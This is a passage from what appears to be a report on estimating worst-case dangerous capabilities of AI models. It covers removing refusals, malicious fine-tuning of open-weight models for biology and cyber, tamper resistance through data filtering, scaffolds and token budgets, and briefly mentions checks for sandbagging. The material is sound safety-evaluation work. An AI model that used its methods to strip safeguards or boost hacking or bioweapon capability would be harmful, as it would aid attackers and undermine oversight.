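The differences are small and go in both directions, so refusals probably don't explain why Astra fell short. The helpful-only version did worse on the protein test. That may be chance, or removing the refusals may have reduced its ability, which is why the second check matters. OpenAI reports the higher of the two scores on that test, which is a sensible precaution in either case.

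The card mentions no helpful-only version in its sections on cyber and AI self-improvement. This matters little for cyber, because refusals could only have lowered Astra's scores, and OpenAI still concluded that it had reached the Critical level. Refusals could have contributed to OpenAI's conclusion that Astra was below the threshold for self-improvement, but a model has little reason to refuse the tasks used there, such as debugging research code.

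Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 defines a helpful-only version as one that "does not include any safeguards". Anthropic ran its automated chemical and biological tests on a helpful-only version and several training snapshots, and reported the highest score among them on each test. It also tested whether Opus 5 could run a political or commercial influence campaign by itself. The released model refused, which did not show whether it was capable of doing so, but a helpful-only version tried and fell well short of running one. Unless the card states otherwise, its other results come from the final model with safeguards in place.

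The two companies may not mean the same thing by "helpful-only". OpenAI describes the version it gave SecureBio as "bio-railfree (helpful-only)", which suggests that it removed only the refusals about biology. Such a model could still refuse a cyber task. Neither company's description includes a maximum refusal rate, so the complaint that Bowen and colleagues made in 2025 about "low-refusal" models still applies.

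Anthropic has also used a Claude model to look for leftover refusals. According to a passage quoted in *Claude Opus 4.6 System Card Part 2*, a commentary on an earlier card, the model checked for refusals and sandbagging in a random sample of 1,000 transcripts from Anthropic's dangerous-capability tests, some of them from a helpful-only version. If developers published the helpful-only version's refusal rate on each test, outsiders could see how much of a low score was still due to refusals.

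## Fine-tuning for the capability under test

An attacker who has removed M's refusals can keep training it to make it better at hacking. Evaluators can try this first through malicious fine-tuning, which means training a model further, as an attacker would, to maximise a dangerous capability.

In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) applied this kind of fine-tuning to gpt-oss-120b, the larger of two models whose weights OpenAI published that August. They note that developers of other open models had estimated possible harm from how often the released version refused unsafe requests. In the gpt-oss model card, the safety report published with the models, OpenAI instead calls for tests that cover the ways a malicious party could feasibly modify the weights, including by fine-tuning.

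### The attacker in the gpt-oss study

Wallace and colleagues assume an attacker who knows machine learning, has good infrastructure for reinforcement learning, can collect specialist data and can spend a seven-figure dollar sum on computing. They also assume the attacker can't train a model as good as gpt-oss from scratch, which makes sense because someone who could would gain little by downloading it.

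The description is more specific than those in most developers' frameworks, but it gives no team size, working time or expiry date. It also leaves out anyone with more resources. METR (2025), one of three outside reviewers of the method, gives the example of a biology start-up that heavily retrains the model and publishes the new weights. OpenAI's threat model did not cover this case, but M's claim would have to, because an attacker could download the start-up's version for free.

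The researchers used the reinforcement learning system with which OpenAI trains its own reasoning models, and few attackers would have a better one. They first added a stage of training that rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests. This reduced refusals to nearly 0% and preserved the model's general abilities. They then trained one version for biology and another for cyber. They left out AI self-improvement, the third risk that OpenAI tracks, because they judged the model far from the threshold and thought a little more training was unlikely to bring it there.

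That threshold is the "High" level in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. In biology, a model reaches it if it can give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats.

### Results in biology

The biology training combined web browsing with specialist questions from public and internal collections. In early experiments, the model was furthest behind human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols, the written instructions for an experiment. The researchers therefore had OpenAI's o3 model insert errors into existing protocols and trained gpt-oss to find them.

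They tested the result on four sets of questions and compared it with human experts and with a helpful-only version of o3, which OpenAI had judged to be below High.

| Test | Expert baseline | Fine-tuned gpt-oss against experts | Against o3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long written answers about stages of creating a biological threat | About 20% | Above | Below |
| Multiple-choice questions on practical know-how | 63% for a strong individual, 80% for the experts' most common answers | Between the two | One point above |
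| ProtocolQA (errors in published protocols) | 54% | Below | Below |
| TroubleshootingBench (errors in unpublished protocols) | 36.4% | Below | Below |

The one-point lead over o3 is probably noise. The paper tested a near-final version of gpt-oss, and in OpenAI's model card, which used the released version, o3 came first on that test too.

SecureBio ran four further biology tests. On average, the fine-tuned model did about as well as o3 and roughly 3 to 5 points better than the open model DeepSeek R1-0528 with browsing. On OpenAI's own tests, Wallace and colleagues also included two other open models, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking. On most of those tests, at least one existing open model scored at or near the level gpt-oss reached before malicious fine-tuning. They concluded that releasing gpt-oss might add a little to the biological capabilities already available but would not significantly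 advance them.

Much of OpenAI's conclusion depended on ProtocolQA. METR notes that o3 had already beaten the expert baseline on three of OpenAI's four biology tests, all but ProtocolQA. An early version of ProtocolQA overestimated performance, so OpenAI corrected it and ran every model again. TroubleshootingBench, which OpenAI introduced in this study, gave some independent support, because o3 and gpt-oss also scored below the expert level on it. But it has only 52 protocols, and OpenAI compared models with experts on one question from each.

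### Results in cyber

For cybersecurity, the researchers used capture-the-flag challenges, in which a contestant breaks into a deliberately vulnerable program or system to find hidden text. They trained the model on 264 challenges, mostly at high-school and college level, and used a separate public set, Cybench, to decide when to stop training. They kept the professional-level challenges for the final test. Using the professional scores to choose the stopping point would have made them an unfair test of skills the model could apply elsewhere.

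The model could browse the web during training, so it could have looked up published solutions. The researchers blocked the sites that carried them and any page containing the hidden text, and they saw no cheating through the browser.

Training seemed to raise the score on professional challenges slightly, but the change was within the margin of error. According to the model card, the cyber version scored 3 percentage points lower than o3.

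The researchers also used five cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where an attack takes several connected steps. Every model scored zero without hints. Wallace and colleagues imply that some attempts succeeded with hints, but the model card reports that no model solved any scenario even then. Either way, these results don't help compare the model with o3, because a test on which both score zero can't show which is better or how close either came to succeeding.

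### Why biology improved more

Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the improvement in biology to removing refusals and to the browsing tool. The effect of refusals is clearest in the long-answer test, where the released model scored zero because it refused to answer and the fine-tuned model beat the expert baseline. Some of this gain should therefore be counted under the step that raised M from 12% to 18%.

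Neither training to remove refusals nor training with a browser helped gpt-oss much in cyber. The original model had never refused a cyber task in these tests, so there were no refusals to remove. Even after training with a browser, the model made no attempt to browse 74% of the time, and browsing helped it progress only 4% of the time.

Most of the model's remaining failures had little to do with security. It misjudged time limits, spent too long on slow commands, mishandled its tools and gave up on promising approaches too early. OpenAI had already trained gpt-oss extensively on long tasks, so a short run on security puzzles was unlikely to fix these habits. A better scaffold might fix them by tracking time and reminding the model of unfinished approaches. The small cyber gain is therefore good evidence that more of the same training would have added little, but weak evidence that the weights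 could do no better.

### The estimate of 367 attempts

The researchers tried three other ways to raise the cyber scores: training on worked solutions, having the model choose among several possible next steps, and allowing more attempts. They report that none added more than four percentage points, and that none would have brought gpt-oss up to o3's level.

The main cyber scores are pass@k scores with 12 attempts (k = 12). To estimate how many attempts would be needed to solve 75% of the professional challenges, Wallace and colleagues fitted this curve to their results:

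pass@k = 100 × (1 − (1 − p)^(k^α))

Here p is the chance of success on one attempt, and α reflects how much repeated attempts resemble each other. If α is 1, the attempts are independent. If it is lower, the model tends to repeat its mistakes, so each new attempt adds less. If p were 10%, reaching 75% would take about 13 independent attempts, but about 173 with α at 0.5. For gpt-oss, the fitted curve reached 75% at 367 attempts.

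Wallace and colleagues call the method naive. The curve always approaches 100%, so the method assumes that enough attempts will solve every challenge. If some challenges are beyond the model, the true number is higher than 367, or no number is enough.

Even so, 367 attempts may not be many for the attacker in this study. At a hypothetical $10 each, they would cost $3,670 per challenge, a tiny part of a seven-figure budget. Wallace and colleagues accept that a well-resourced actor could make that many attempts on a private copy of some software, though probably not on a live system. For work on private copies, the 12-attempt score therefore understates what the attacker they assume could do.

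### What the study left untested

The researchers list several reasons they may have underestimated the model's ability. Their training sets were small and uneven, with many cryptography puzzles but no examples of real, previously unknown software flaws. Their scaffolds were basic, although earlier work had found that dividing a task among several copies of a model can help. They also did no additional pre-training, the stage in which a model learns from large amounts of text. OpenAI had filtered some hazardous material out of the original pre-training data, and restoring it might have raised the biology scores further. The model card describes the professional cyber results as likely lower bounds for similar reasons.

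OpenAI did not fine-tune the rival open models it compared with gpt-oss. This makes gpt-oss look like a bigger addition to what was already available than it was, so the comparison errs toward overstating marginal risk. It does not affect the assessment of absolute risk, which asks whether gpt-oss itself could reach the High capability threshold.

OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group concluded that the model did not reach High in either field, even after this training. Outsiders can't fully check that conclusion. METR made 17 recommendations, six of them urgent, and judged that OpenAI had carried out five of the urgent ones and only partly addressed the sixth, which asked for clear criteria for High. OpenAI replied that it had set thresholds in advance for biology and chemistry, but it did not share them.

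METR's review was also narrow. OpenAI considered only recommendations it could carry out within 14 business days, and METR did not assess whether publishing the weights was a good idea. The review supports the way OpenAI trained and tested the model more than the decision to publish.

### Three ways to train, and what each can reveal

Evaluators who want to fine-tune a model have three main methods, and each can miss abilities that another would bring out.

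| Method | What the evaluator needs | What it can reveal | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | Worked solutions | Skills the model can pick up by imitation | The quality and range of the solutions |
| Reinforcement learning | Tasks that a program can score | Skills the model already shows occasionally | Little to learn from tasks it never solves |
| Continued pre-training | A large body of text on the subject | Abilities held back by missing knowledge | Finding the text, and possible damage to other skills |

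Supervised fine-tuning usually takes the least compute, since the model trains on existing solutions instead of generating its own. The main difficulty is getting the solutions. Wallace and colleagues used successful attempts from an internal predecessor of o3 and found no improvement. They also had gpt-oss reword the solutions, in case another model's style was the obstacle, but this didn't help either. An outside attacker could not have used that internal model, so the negative result is fairly informative about this method, at least for gpt-oss on these puzzles.

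Reinforcement learning takes a lot of computing because the model produces its own attempts, often many for each task. The model can discover approaches that no example contained, but it needs an occasional success to learn from. A model that always scores zero on a cyber range gets no useful signal from a reward for completing it, so the evaluator would have to reward partial progress or start with easier tasks.

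Continued pre-training is the natural choice when the model lacks knowledge. The compute it requires depends mainly on the amount of text, and afterwards the evaluator may have to restore the model's ability to follow instructions or use tools. Wallace and colleagues had some indirect evidence that continued pre-training would not have helped gpt-oss much. The model did no worse in biology than OpenAI's o4-mini, which had similar general ability but had been trained without the same cut in biology data. This suggests that the cut made little difference. But OpenAI had only roughly halved several biology datasets, which may have left plenty to learn from, and the comparison provides little evidence about the hazardous documents that OpenAI had filtered out altogether.

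M's testers could use all three methods. Suppose they collect 400 cyber tasks that don't overlap with the 100 held-out ones, and set 50 of them aside to decide when to stop training. Supervised fine-tuning raises M's held-out score from 18% to 20%, and reinforcement learning raises it to 24%. They then try continued pre-training on security manuals, followed by the same reinforcement learning, and get 23%. The testers take the best of the three results, 24%, as M's score.

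If the testers have spent only $400,000 of the $1 million budget, they also have to explain why they stopped. A flat score on the 50 validation tasks late in the run is a reasonable explanation, but it may only mean that M had stopped learning from the other 350 tasks. M might improve further if trained on new tasks of intermediate difficulty.

### Resistance up to a stated amount of training

Some researchers try to build models that are hard to retrain for harm. Their claims have the same form as M's but cover only a model's resistance to a particular kind of further training, up to a stated amount.

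O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tested whether a model resists fine-tuning better if it never learned the dangerous subject. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, each on about 550 billion tokens (short pieces of text, often a word or part of one). For some models, they first removed documents related to biological threats. They flagged documents with a list of keywords, and in one version a small classifier then reviewed some of them. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing used for training, and the researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities.

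They then attacked the models by training them on 24,453 scientific documents about the missing subject, which they call adversarial fine-tuning, though it closely resembles continued pre-training. The filtered models still showed substantial resistance after 10,000 training steps and about 300 million tokens, more than ten times the resistance of the best defences added after training. One of those defences, circuit breaking, scrambles a model's internal processing of harmful material. It quickly stopped working even when the further training used ordinary Wikipedia text. The same text did not restore the filtered models' missing knowledge.

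O'Brien and colleagues consider whether this is enough fine-tuning and say it is "not a very large amount" in absolute terms. The attack used about 0.06% as many tokens as the original training, while Anthropic's 2023 policy allowed for techniques costing up to 1% of the training cost, about 18 times as much. The attack took about 17 hours on two graphics processors, which would cost about $136 at a hypothetical $4 per processor-hour. A larger model would cost more to train, but anyone able to run this attack could afford to run it for much longer.

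The researchers expect good training data to be the harder thing to get. The benchmark project that supplied their documents cost more than $200,000, and they suggest that an attacker might have to spend tens of thousands of dollars and find expert help. That could stop an amateur, but it would not stop the ten professionals in M's claim, who have $1 million, unless the data were impossible to buy or assemble.

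The stated resistance also assumes that the model has to answer from memory. The filtered models answered well when the researchers gave them a relevant scientific abstract. Adding circuit breaking prevented this, but no combination of defences withstood further training and supplied text together. O'Brien and colleagues reply that if an attacker can find the text with a search tool, a person could read it without the model, so the model may add little. This is persuasive for simple facts, but less so for a long task in which the model has to combine many documents.

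The models studied were small, had no training as assistants or agents, and were tested only on biology questions. The result shows that filtering can make knowledge hard to restore, but it doesn't establish how hard restoring it would be in a frontier model.

Evidence from other models is mixed. *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (2025) studied models trained on biological data, whose developers had also begun to leave out hazardous material, and found that fine-tuning could recover harmful capabilities. For one of these models, Evo 2, a simple statistical model applied to its internal activity could predict virulence and the effects of mutations about as well as a model trained on unfiltered data, without any fine-tuning of Evo 2. Testers who look only at a model's outputs, or only at how it responds to fine-tuning, would miss this way of extracting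 the capability.

Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, suggest that the success of data filtering may depend on how developers do it. They cite gpt-oss as a case where it was ineffective, but note that model cards often omit how much data a developer removed, which makes precise comparison difficult. They conclude more broadly that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, so a defence can only make removing them more burdensome. Calling a model "tamper-resistant" therefore means little without specifying how much training, and what kind, its safeguards withstood.

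The results for some defences depend partly on assuming a limited attacker. *Gradient Immunity* (2026) proposes publishing most of a model's weights while locking a small part that matters for safety, for instance by freezing or encrypting it. The paper excludes attackers who remove, replace or independently retrain the locked part, because this would cost much more than ordinary fine-tuning. It also argues that an attacker with far greater resources could train a separate harmful model instead. These exclusions are reasonable for a claim about casual misuse, but M's actor may have enough money to replace the locked part and not enough to build a comparable model.

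### Later open models

The gpt-oss results can't support claims about later open models, several of which are much stronger. Zhang notes that DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, released in December 2025, scored higher than OpenAI's GPT-5 on many reasoning tests. Wallace and colleagues had warned that even small open models might reach High if progress continued at a similar pace.

*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev et al., 2026) says that developers should treat worst-case tests under adversarial fine-tuning as a necessary step before open release. The recommendation matters partly because Concordia AI, a social enterprise that works on AI safety, wrote the framework with Z.AI, a Chinese company that publishes open models. The framework also recommends testing again when a developer changes the training data, the training methods or the model's use of tools.

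The framework describes the staged release of one such model, GLM-5.3. Selected security partners first tested it in controlled settings. The developer then widened access through an API and released the full weights only after safety evaluations were complete. Such a delay gives testers time to fine-tune the model while the developer can still withhold the weights. But the framework doesn't specify whether anyone did so, and "safety evaluations" could mean tests of the released version alone.

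In August 2026, Zhang described the dominant procedure before release as automated benchmarks, expert red-teaming and trials of how much a model helps people. The list does not include fine-tuning, which suggests that fine-tuning had not become routine, though some developers may have repeated OpenAI's test. A repeat would have to train the model in the dangerous subject, because removing refusals was only the first part of OpenAI's test. The developer would also have to publish the attacker's assumed budget and the scores on held-out tasks so that outsiders could tell how strong an attack the model had withstood.

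## Adding scaffolds, tools and computing time

After fine-tuning, M scored 24% in a very simple scaffold. An attacker with six months would probably build a better scaffold, so M's testers have to try to build one too.

A scaffold, or harness, sends the model a prompt, finds the command in its answer, runs the command, adds the output to the next prompt and repeats. In 2024, Anthropic tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet in a scaffold with only two tools, one for running commands and one for editing files. Even this simple scaffold needed adjusting, because the model sometimes gave the wrong location for a file after moving to another folder. Anthropic changed the editing tool to require the full location every time.

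Scaffolds can also contain search tools, rules for what stays in memory, written guidance for particular kinds of task, calls to other models, votes among several answers, and steps in which the model criticises its own work. Gundlach, Brown and colleagues list these components in a comparison of scaffolds based on data from a public leaderboard.

The same weights score differently in different scaffolds because the scaffold controls what is in the prompt, and the model's next step depends on the prompt. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes an example from ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games without instructions, scored by how few actions a player needs compared with people. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so GPT-5.6 Sol had to work out the game again at each move. The harness also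 dropped the oldest messages once the record passed 175,000 characters. OpenAI kept the reasoning and replaced the deletions with compaction, which summarises older material. Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote about a sixth as much text.

### METR's experiment in 2024

In March 2024, METR published an early attempt to measure such gains, partly to help evaluators decide how much safety margin to add to their results. It used 195 fairly easy tasks, including programming, repairing servers and answering research questions. Only two were hacking tasks. METR built four scaffolds of increasing complexity:

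- **Basic** had a short prompt and could run commands and Python code.
- **Chat** used OpenAI's own format for messages and tool calls.
- **All tools** added web browsing, file editing, image viewing and aids for structured reasoning.
- **All tools with a reward model** generated eight possible actions at each step and took the one that a second model rated highest. METR had trained this second model on 8,947 human ratings.

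With the basic scaffold, the raw pretrained version of GPT-4 solved 5% of the tasks, and the June 2023 release, which OpenAI had post-trained, solved 30%. METR's most complex scaffold raised the release's score to 38%, but this increase was not statistically significant.

The rise from 5% to 30% was about as large as the difference between GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 in METR's best scaffold. This is good evidence that testing a raw pretrained model can miss most of what it can do after further training. But METR spent only a day or two on prompts for the raw model, so more effort might have narrowed the gap.

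Chance could explain the 8-point gain, but the experiment did not show that scaffolds add little. If the 95% confidence interval around 8 points includes zero and is roughly symmetrical, it also includes about 16. METR had no access to the weights, left out several obvious techniques and expected substantial room for improvement. However, it had chosen some tasks because a similar agent could sometimes solve them, which may have exaggerated the differences between scaffolds.

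METR also tried two public scaffolds, AutoGPT and a version of ReAct (a simple loop in which the model acts, sees the result and acts again). Both did noticeably worse than METR's basic scaffold with the same model. A tester who picks a well-known scaffold can therefore lower a model's score by accident.

### Three scaffolds on the same questions

More recent models still depend on their scaffolds. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) compared three scaffolds on GAIA, a set of questions that require web searches, file reading and several steps of reasoning. One was a ReAct loop. Another had the same model act as planner, actor and rater. The third had the model write a complete plan before using any tools. Five models made three attempts at each of 139 questions, 53 at Level 1 and 86 at the harder Level 2.

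The table gives the difference, in percentage points, between each model's scores with its best and worst scaffolds. A software fault made many of the Claude models' attempts fail, mostly in the two more complex scaffolds. The first two columns of figures exclude those attempts, and the last counts them as wrong answers.

| Model | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 2, faults counted as wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
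| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 25 | 26 | 20 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 13 | 22 | 10 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 3 | 28 | 14 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 6 | 17 | 17 |
| GPT-5.5 | 4 | 6 | 6 |

Opus 4.7 had the largest difference, scoring 56% in the ReAct loop and 84% with the planner, actor and rater. Starace had predicted that more capable models would depend less on the scaffold. Among the Claude models, this held at Level 1, but at Level 2 the most capable model had the largest gap. A developer therefore can't assume that the elicitation gap will shrink as its models improve.

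The ReAct loop had different tools from the other two scaffolds, including a web browser in place of a search tool, so the 28-point difference doesn't measure the effect of planning alone. Gemini's results are a cleaner comparison because it used the same tools in both runs, scoring 75% with the planner, actor and rater and 86% with the advance plan. The difference in tools matters less for a claim about weights, because an attacker can change the tools and the loop together. A tester who had run only the ReAct loop would have underestimated Opus by at least 28 points.

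No scaffold was best for every model. Gemini got the study's highest Level 2 score with the advance plan, but Haiku scored only 23% with it at Level 1, well below its results with the other two scaffolds. Half of the 30 combinations of model, scaffold and level were incomplete, and Starace switched off the models' extended reasoning to control costs, so even the best scores probably understate what these models could do.

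### Where an older 29-point gap came from

Starace compares this result with a gap of similar size for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which scored 33% in one scaffold and 62.2% in another on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems. Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) report both scores in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*. They measured the 33% themselves, in a simple scaffold that stopped after 50 messages, and took the 62.2% from a public leaderboard.

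The leaderboard score belonged to a commercial coding assistant. According to *Aide*, its entry in the AI Agent Index, the assistant explored several attempts in parallel and used scoring rules to judge the model's actions. The 29 points therefore reflect more computing time as well as a better scaffold.

The upgraded version of the same model scored 49% with Anthropic's own two-tool scaffold, which let it work until it stopped on its own or ran out of context (the amount of text it can take in at once). Anthropic reports that many successful runs took hundreds of turns, so a limit of 50 messages would have cut them short. Much of the difference between 33% and 49% may therefore have come from the longer runs, though the prompts and tools also differed.

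Pimpale and colleagues forecast benchmark scores for January 2026 with little elicitation and with the best elicitation. Their forecasts for SWE-bench Verified were 54% and 87%. Their forecasts for the cyber test Cybench were much closer, at 55% and 66%, which they thought was probably because far fewer people had worked on getting high Cybench scores. A small gap between an ordinary score and the best known one may therefore mean only that few people have tried to raise the score.

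### Two scores for GPT-6 Astra

In September 2026, ARC Prize, the foundation that runs ARC-AGI-3, tested GPT-6 Astra in two harnesses on games it keeps partly private. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives best scores of 62.7% in the Standard harness and 99.9% in the Provider Adapter. The Standard harness carries forward only the notes the model writes. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning and uses compaction, the same two changes OpenAI had made for Sol.

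| Reasoning effort | Standard: score and cost | Provider Adapter: score and cost |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7%, $26,098 | 98.6%, $17,332 |
| High | 54.8%, $40,705 | 99.9%, $18,817 |
| None | 35.2%, $49,791 | 96.7%, $23,457 |

More computing can't explain the difference, because the Provider Adapter was cheaper at every level of effort. Astra scored 34 points higher in the Provider Adapter with reasoning effort set to none than in the Standard harness at maximum effort.

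ARC Prize reports both because the Standard harness allows a fair comparison between models from different companies, while the Provider Adapter measures how well a model does with the features its developer designed for it. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, many reports, including the outlet's own, compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%. Sol's score came from the Standard harness, on which Astra scored 62.7%.

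A claim about Astra's weights would have to start from 99.9%, because anyone running the weights on their own machines could save the reasoning and write a program to summarise it. Other models may have gained as much from a different harness. Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* reports that score for Claude Opus 5, which had an official score of 30.16%. But this is a harness maker's claim about its own product, so it is much weaker evidence than ARC Prize's tests.

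### When another scaffold makes no difference

A more elaborate scaffold does not always raise the score. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) compared METR's general-purpose scaffolds with two commercial ones that Anthropic and OpenAI had optimised for their own models. It measured time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes with a 50% success rate. When METR repeatedly resampled its results, Claude Code beat METR's ReAct loop in 50.7% of the samples with Claude Opus 4.5, and Codex beat METR's scaffold in only 14.5% with GPT-5.

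METR suggests that the commercial scaffolds had less of an advantage because people normally use them interactively. GPT-5 sometimes ended a run in Codex by offering more help, even though there was no user to reply. Gundlach and colleagues found that Claude models did exceptionally well in Claude Code on a different test, in which models reproduce published research.

Most of the large gaps in these studies appeared where the weaker scaffold lacked something basic, such as memory, a suitable tool or enough steps. METR's 2026 comparison found little difference between scaffolds that already had these basics. Testers should therefore look for missing basics before trying more elaborate designs. However, this pattern comes from only a few studies, mostly of ordinary work and puzzles, and other kinds of scaffold might work better on dangerous tasks.

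### Repeated attempts

A scaffold can also make many attempts at one task. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, it fails with probability 1 − p, and k independent attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^k. The chance of at least one success is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^k

A model that has a 2% chance of success per attempt has an 87% chance (1 − 0.98^100) of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts. A tester who made only ten attempts would see all ten fail 82% of the time, and might wrongly conclude that the model could not do the task.

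The formula applies to a single task, so using a model's average score over many tasks can be badly misleading. Suppose a model succeeds in 2% of its attempts across 100 tasks. If its chance of success is 2% on every task, it would solve about 87 of them with 100 attempts at each. If it always solves two tasks and never solves the other 98, it would still solve only two with the same number of attempts.

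Attempts at the same task can also fail for a shared reason. A model may misread an instruction the same way each time, or lack a fact that every solution requires. Verdent's *SWE-bench Verified Technical Report*, a coding company's report on its own product, gives a success rate of 82% with one attempt and 88% with three. The formula would predict over 99% with three if every task had an 82% chance of success on each attempt and the attempts were independent. OpenAI's fitted curve for gpt-oss allowed for such shared failures. Testers can make attempts less alike by varying the prompt or the scaffold, as a determined attacker would.

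One success in a hundred is useful only to an attacker who can tell which attempt it was. This is often easy in hacking, because the scaffold can automatically check whether a program gives control of a private copy of the server. In biology, someone with 100 candidate protocols might have to try each one in a laboratory. Software repair is somewhere in between. In Anthropic's 2024 evaluations, the model had no access to the tests that decided its score, and it often treated failed repairs as successful.

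An imperfect check can remove much of the benefit. Suppose 2% of attempts are right, and an automatic check accepts all of those but also accepts 5% of the wrong ones. Of all accepted attempts, the share that are right is

0.02 / (0.02 + 0.98 × 0.05) = 29%

An attacker who used the first accepted attempt would fail 71% of the time, however many attempts the scaffold could make. If checking is easy and reliable, testers should count a task as solved when any attempt succeeds. Otherwise, they should make the scaffold choose one attempt, using only information an attacker would have.

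Published scores need to include the number of attempts for the same reason. Astra scored 99.2% on a test of working out how compiled programs function, but Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, notes that this score is for success within four attempts. If the four attempts at each task were independent, the average score for a single attempt could be anywhere from about 70% to 99.2%.

### Choosing a token budget

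Testers also have to decide how long each attempt may last, usually by setting a token budget, which limits how much text the model can read and write while working on a task. A low limit can hide abilities completely. AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, found that about 8% of its narrow cyber tasks were solved only with budgets of 10 million tokens or more, and some took up to 50 million. On software engineering tasks, raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance by about 25%.

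METR's 2024 experiment allowed 500,000 tokens per task, at least ten times what METR thought an efficient solution would need, and its agents had stopped improving by that point. That limit would be far too low for many current tests. AISI and the security company Irregular found that newer models gain more from large budgets than older ones. The number of tokens a model needs also grows with the time a human expert would take on the same task, according to The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents*. A budget that was large enough for an older model or a short task may therefore be too small for a newer model or a longer task.

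AISI deliberately uses a low limit of 2.5 million tokens to track progress in cyber skills over time. ITPro's *AI is getting better at security* explains that a fixed limit keeps the results comparable, and that without it success rates would be too high for AISI to calculate a time horizon. The limit is reasonable for measuring a trend, but the resulting scores don't show the most a model could do. In AISI's simulated networks, Claude Mythos Preview was still improving at 100 million tokens, and AISI expected it to improve further with more.

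Evidence also suggests that extra computing eventually stops helping. MIRI's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* found diminishing returns, with a plateau for the models of every period it examined. It estimates that a model trained with a tenth as much computing needs roughly 25 times as much when it is run to compensate. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) found that success in attacking systems rose steadily with spending, while the strongest models came close to their best results in defending them within about 20 tool calls. A plateau is therefore useful evidence only about the model, scaffold and kind of task tested.

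For a claim like M's, testers can start with the attacker's budget. At a hypothetical $5 per million tokens, 100 million tokens would cost $500 per task, or $50,000 for all 100 tasks. That is 5% of the attacker's $1 million, so testers could hardly justify limiting each task to 1 million tokens on grounds of cost.

Evaluators can then check whether the budget still limits the score. METR ran its 2024 agents with one generous budget and calculated afterwards what they would have scored had each run stopped earlier. Plotting score against budget shows where the score levels off. The budget axis should be logarithmic, with equal steps for each tenfold increase, because a score that rises steadily with each tenfold increase looks like a plateau on an ordinary axis.

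This calculation is less reliable if the agent knows its limit, since it may rush to submit an answer as it nears that limit. In its 2026 comparison, METR told the agents how many tokens they had left. The score for Opus 4.5 in Claude Code had not clearly levelled off at 8 million tokens, so METR reran the test with 32 million. The time horizon barely changed, which is better evidence of a plateau than the shape of the first curve.

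### When to stop searching for scaffolds

Gundlach and colleagues recommend measuring a system's maximum capability by running it in several scaffolds and taking the best result, but they don't specify how many scaffolds to try. As with fine-tuning, testers should use separate tasks to choose between designs and keep the held-out tasks for the final measurement. *Frontier Capability Assessments*, an industry report from the Frontier Model Forum, recommends applying the same prompting techniques to every model in a comparison. That makes the comparison fair, but to support a claim about one model's weights, testers should adapt the scaffold to that model as far as they can.

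The attacker's effort is a rough guide to how long the search should last. Starace reports that METR spent two to three engineer-weeks, either per model or in total, tuning scaffolds for two models in its main paper on time horizons, and less on the others. M's claim covers an attacker with ten engineers and six months, or about 260 engineer-weeks. The attacker would not spend all of that time on scaffolds, but a developer that stopped after three engineer-weeks would need a good reason to think more time would add little.

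M's testers try six scaffolds on the 50 tasks they set aside during fine-tuning. Two are public designs for hacking tasks, and the other four are their own. The best one saves M's reasoning, summarises old output and keeps track of time. It also makes five attempts at each task and submits the one that passes its checks. The last three designs they try bring no improvement.

The testers then run M in the best scaffold on the 100 held-out tasks, with 40 million tokens for each. M solves 29% of the tasks within 2 million tokens per task, 31% within 10 million, and no more after that. M had been fine-tuned in a simpler scaffold, so they also train it for longer in the new one, as an attacker could. This version scores 30%.

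The testers therefore take 31% as M's score. With only 100 tasks, the rise from 24% could be partly luck, as METR's 8 points could have been. But the developer is trying to show that M falls short of 60%, so it has to start from the highest score the testers reached, even if the improvement is not statistically significant.

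## Telling a real limit from a failed test

M failed 69 of the 100 held-out tasks even in its best scaffold. A failure may mean M can't do the task, or only that something went wrong in the test. For instance, the scaffold may have cut off part of the instructions, or M may have submitted an answer without checking it. An attacker could fix such faults in an afternoon, so testers have to look for them before accepting 31% as M's score.

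### METR's three kinds of failure

In March 2024, METR (formerly ARC Evals) published elicitation guidelines that include a procedure for telling a real limit from a failed test. Testers use a development set of tasks to try anything that might improve the model, and a separate test set to score it.

They start with basic elicitation, which means fine-tuning the model to follow instructions and use tools, then putting it in the best scaffold available. The scaffold needs at least a command line, room to reason and a way to handle tasks too long for the model's context. If a new model handles its tools noticeably worse than older models did, this stage isn't finished.

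They then sort the remaining failures into three categories. A spurious failure has little to do with ability, and it has an easy fix that works on almost any task. A real failure has no obvious fix. A trade-off has an easy fix for one kind of task, but the same fix may do harm on others. Here is how testers might classify three hypothetical failures by M:

| What happened | Category | Why | What happens on the test set |
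|---|---|---|---|
| The scaffold cut off the end of the instructions, so M attacked the wrong server | Spurious | It is a bug, and the repair helps on every task | Testers fix it |
| M misunderstood how the target encrypts its files | Real | Nobody knows a quick way to correct the reasoning | The failure stands |
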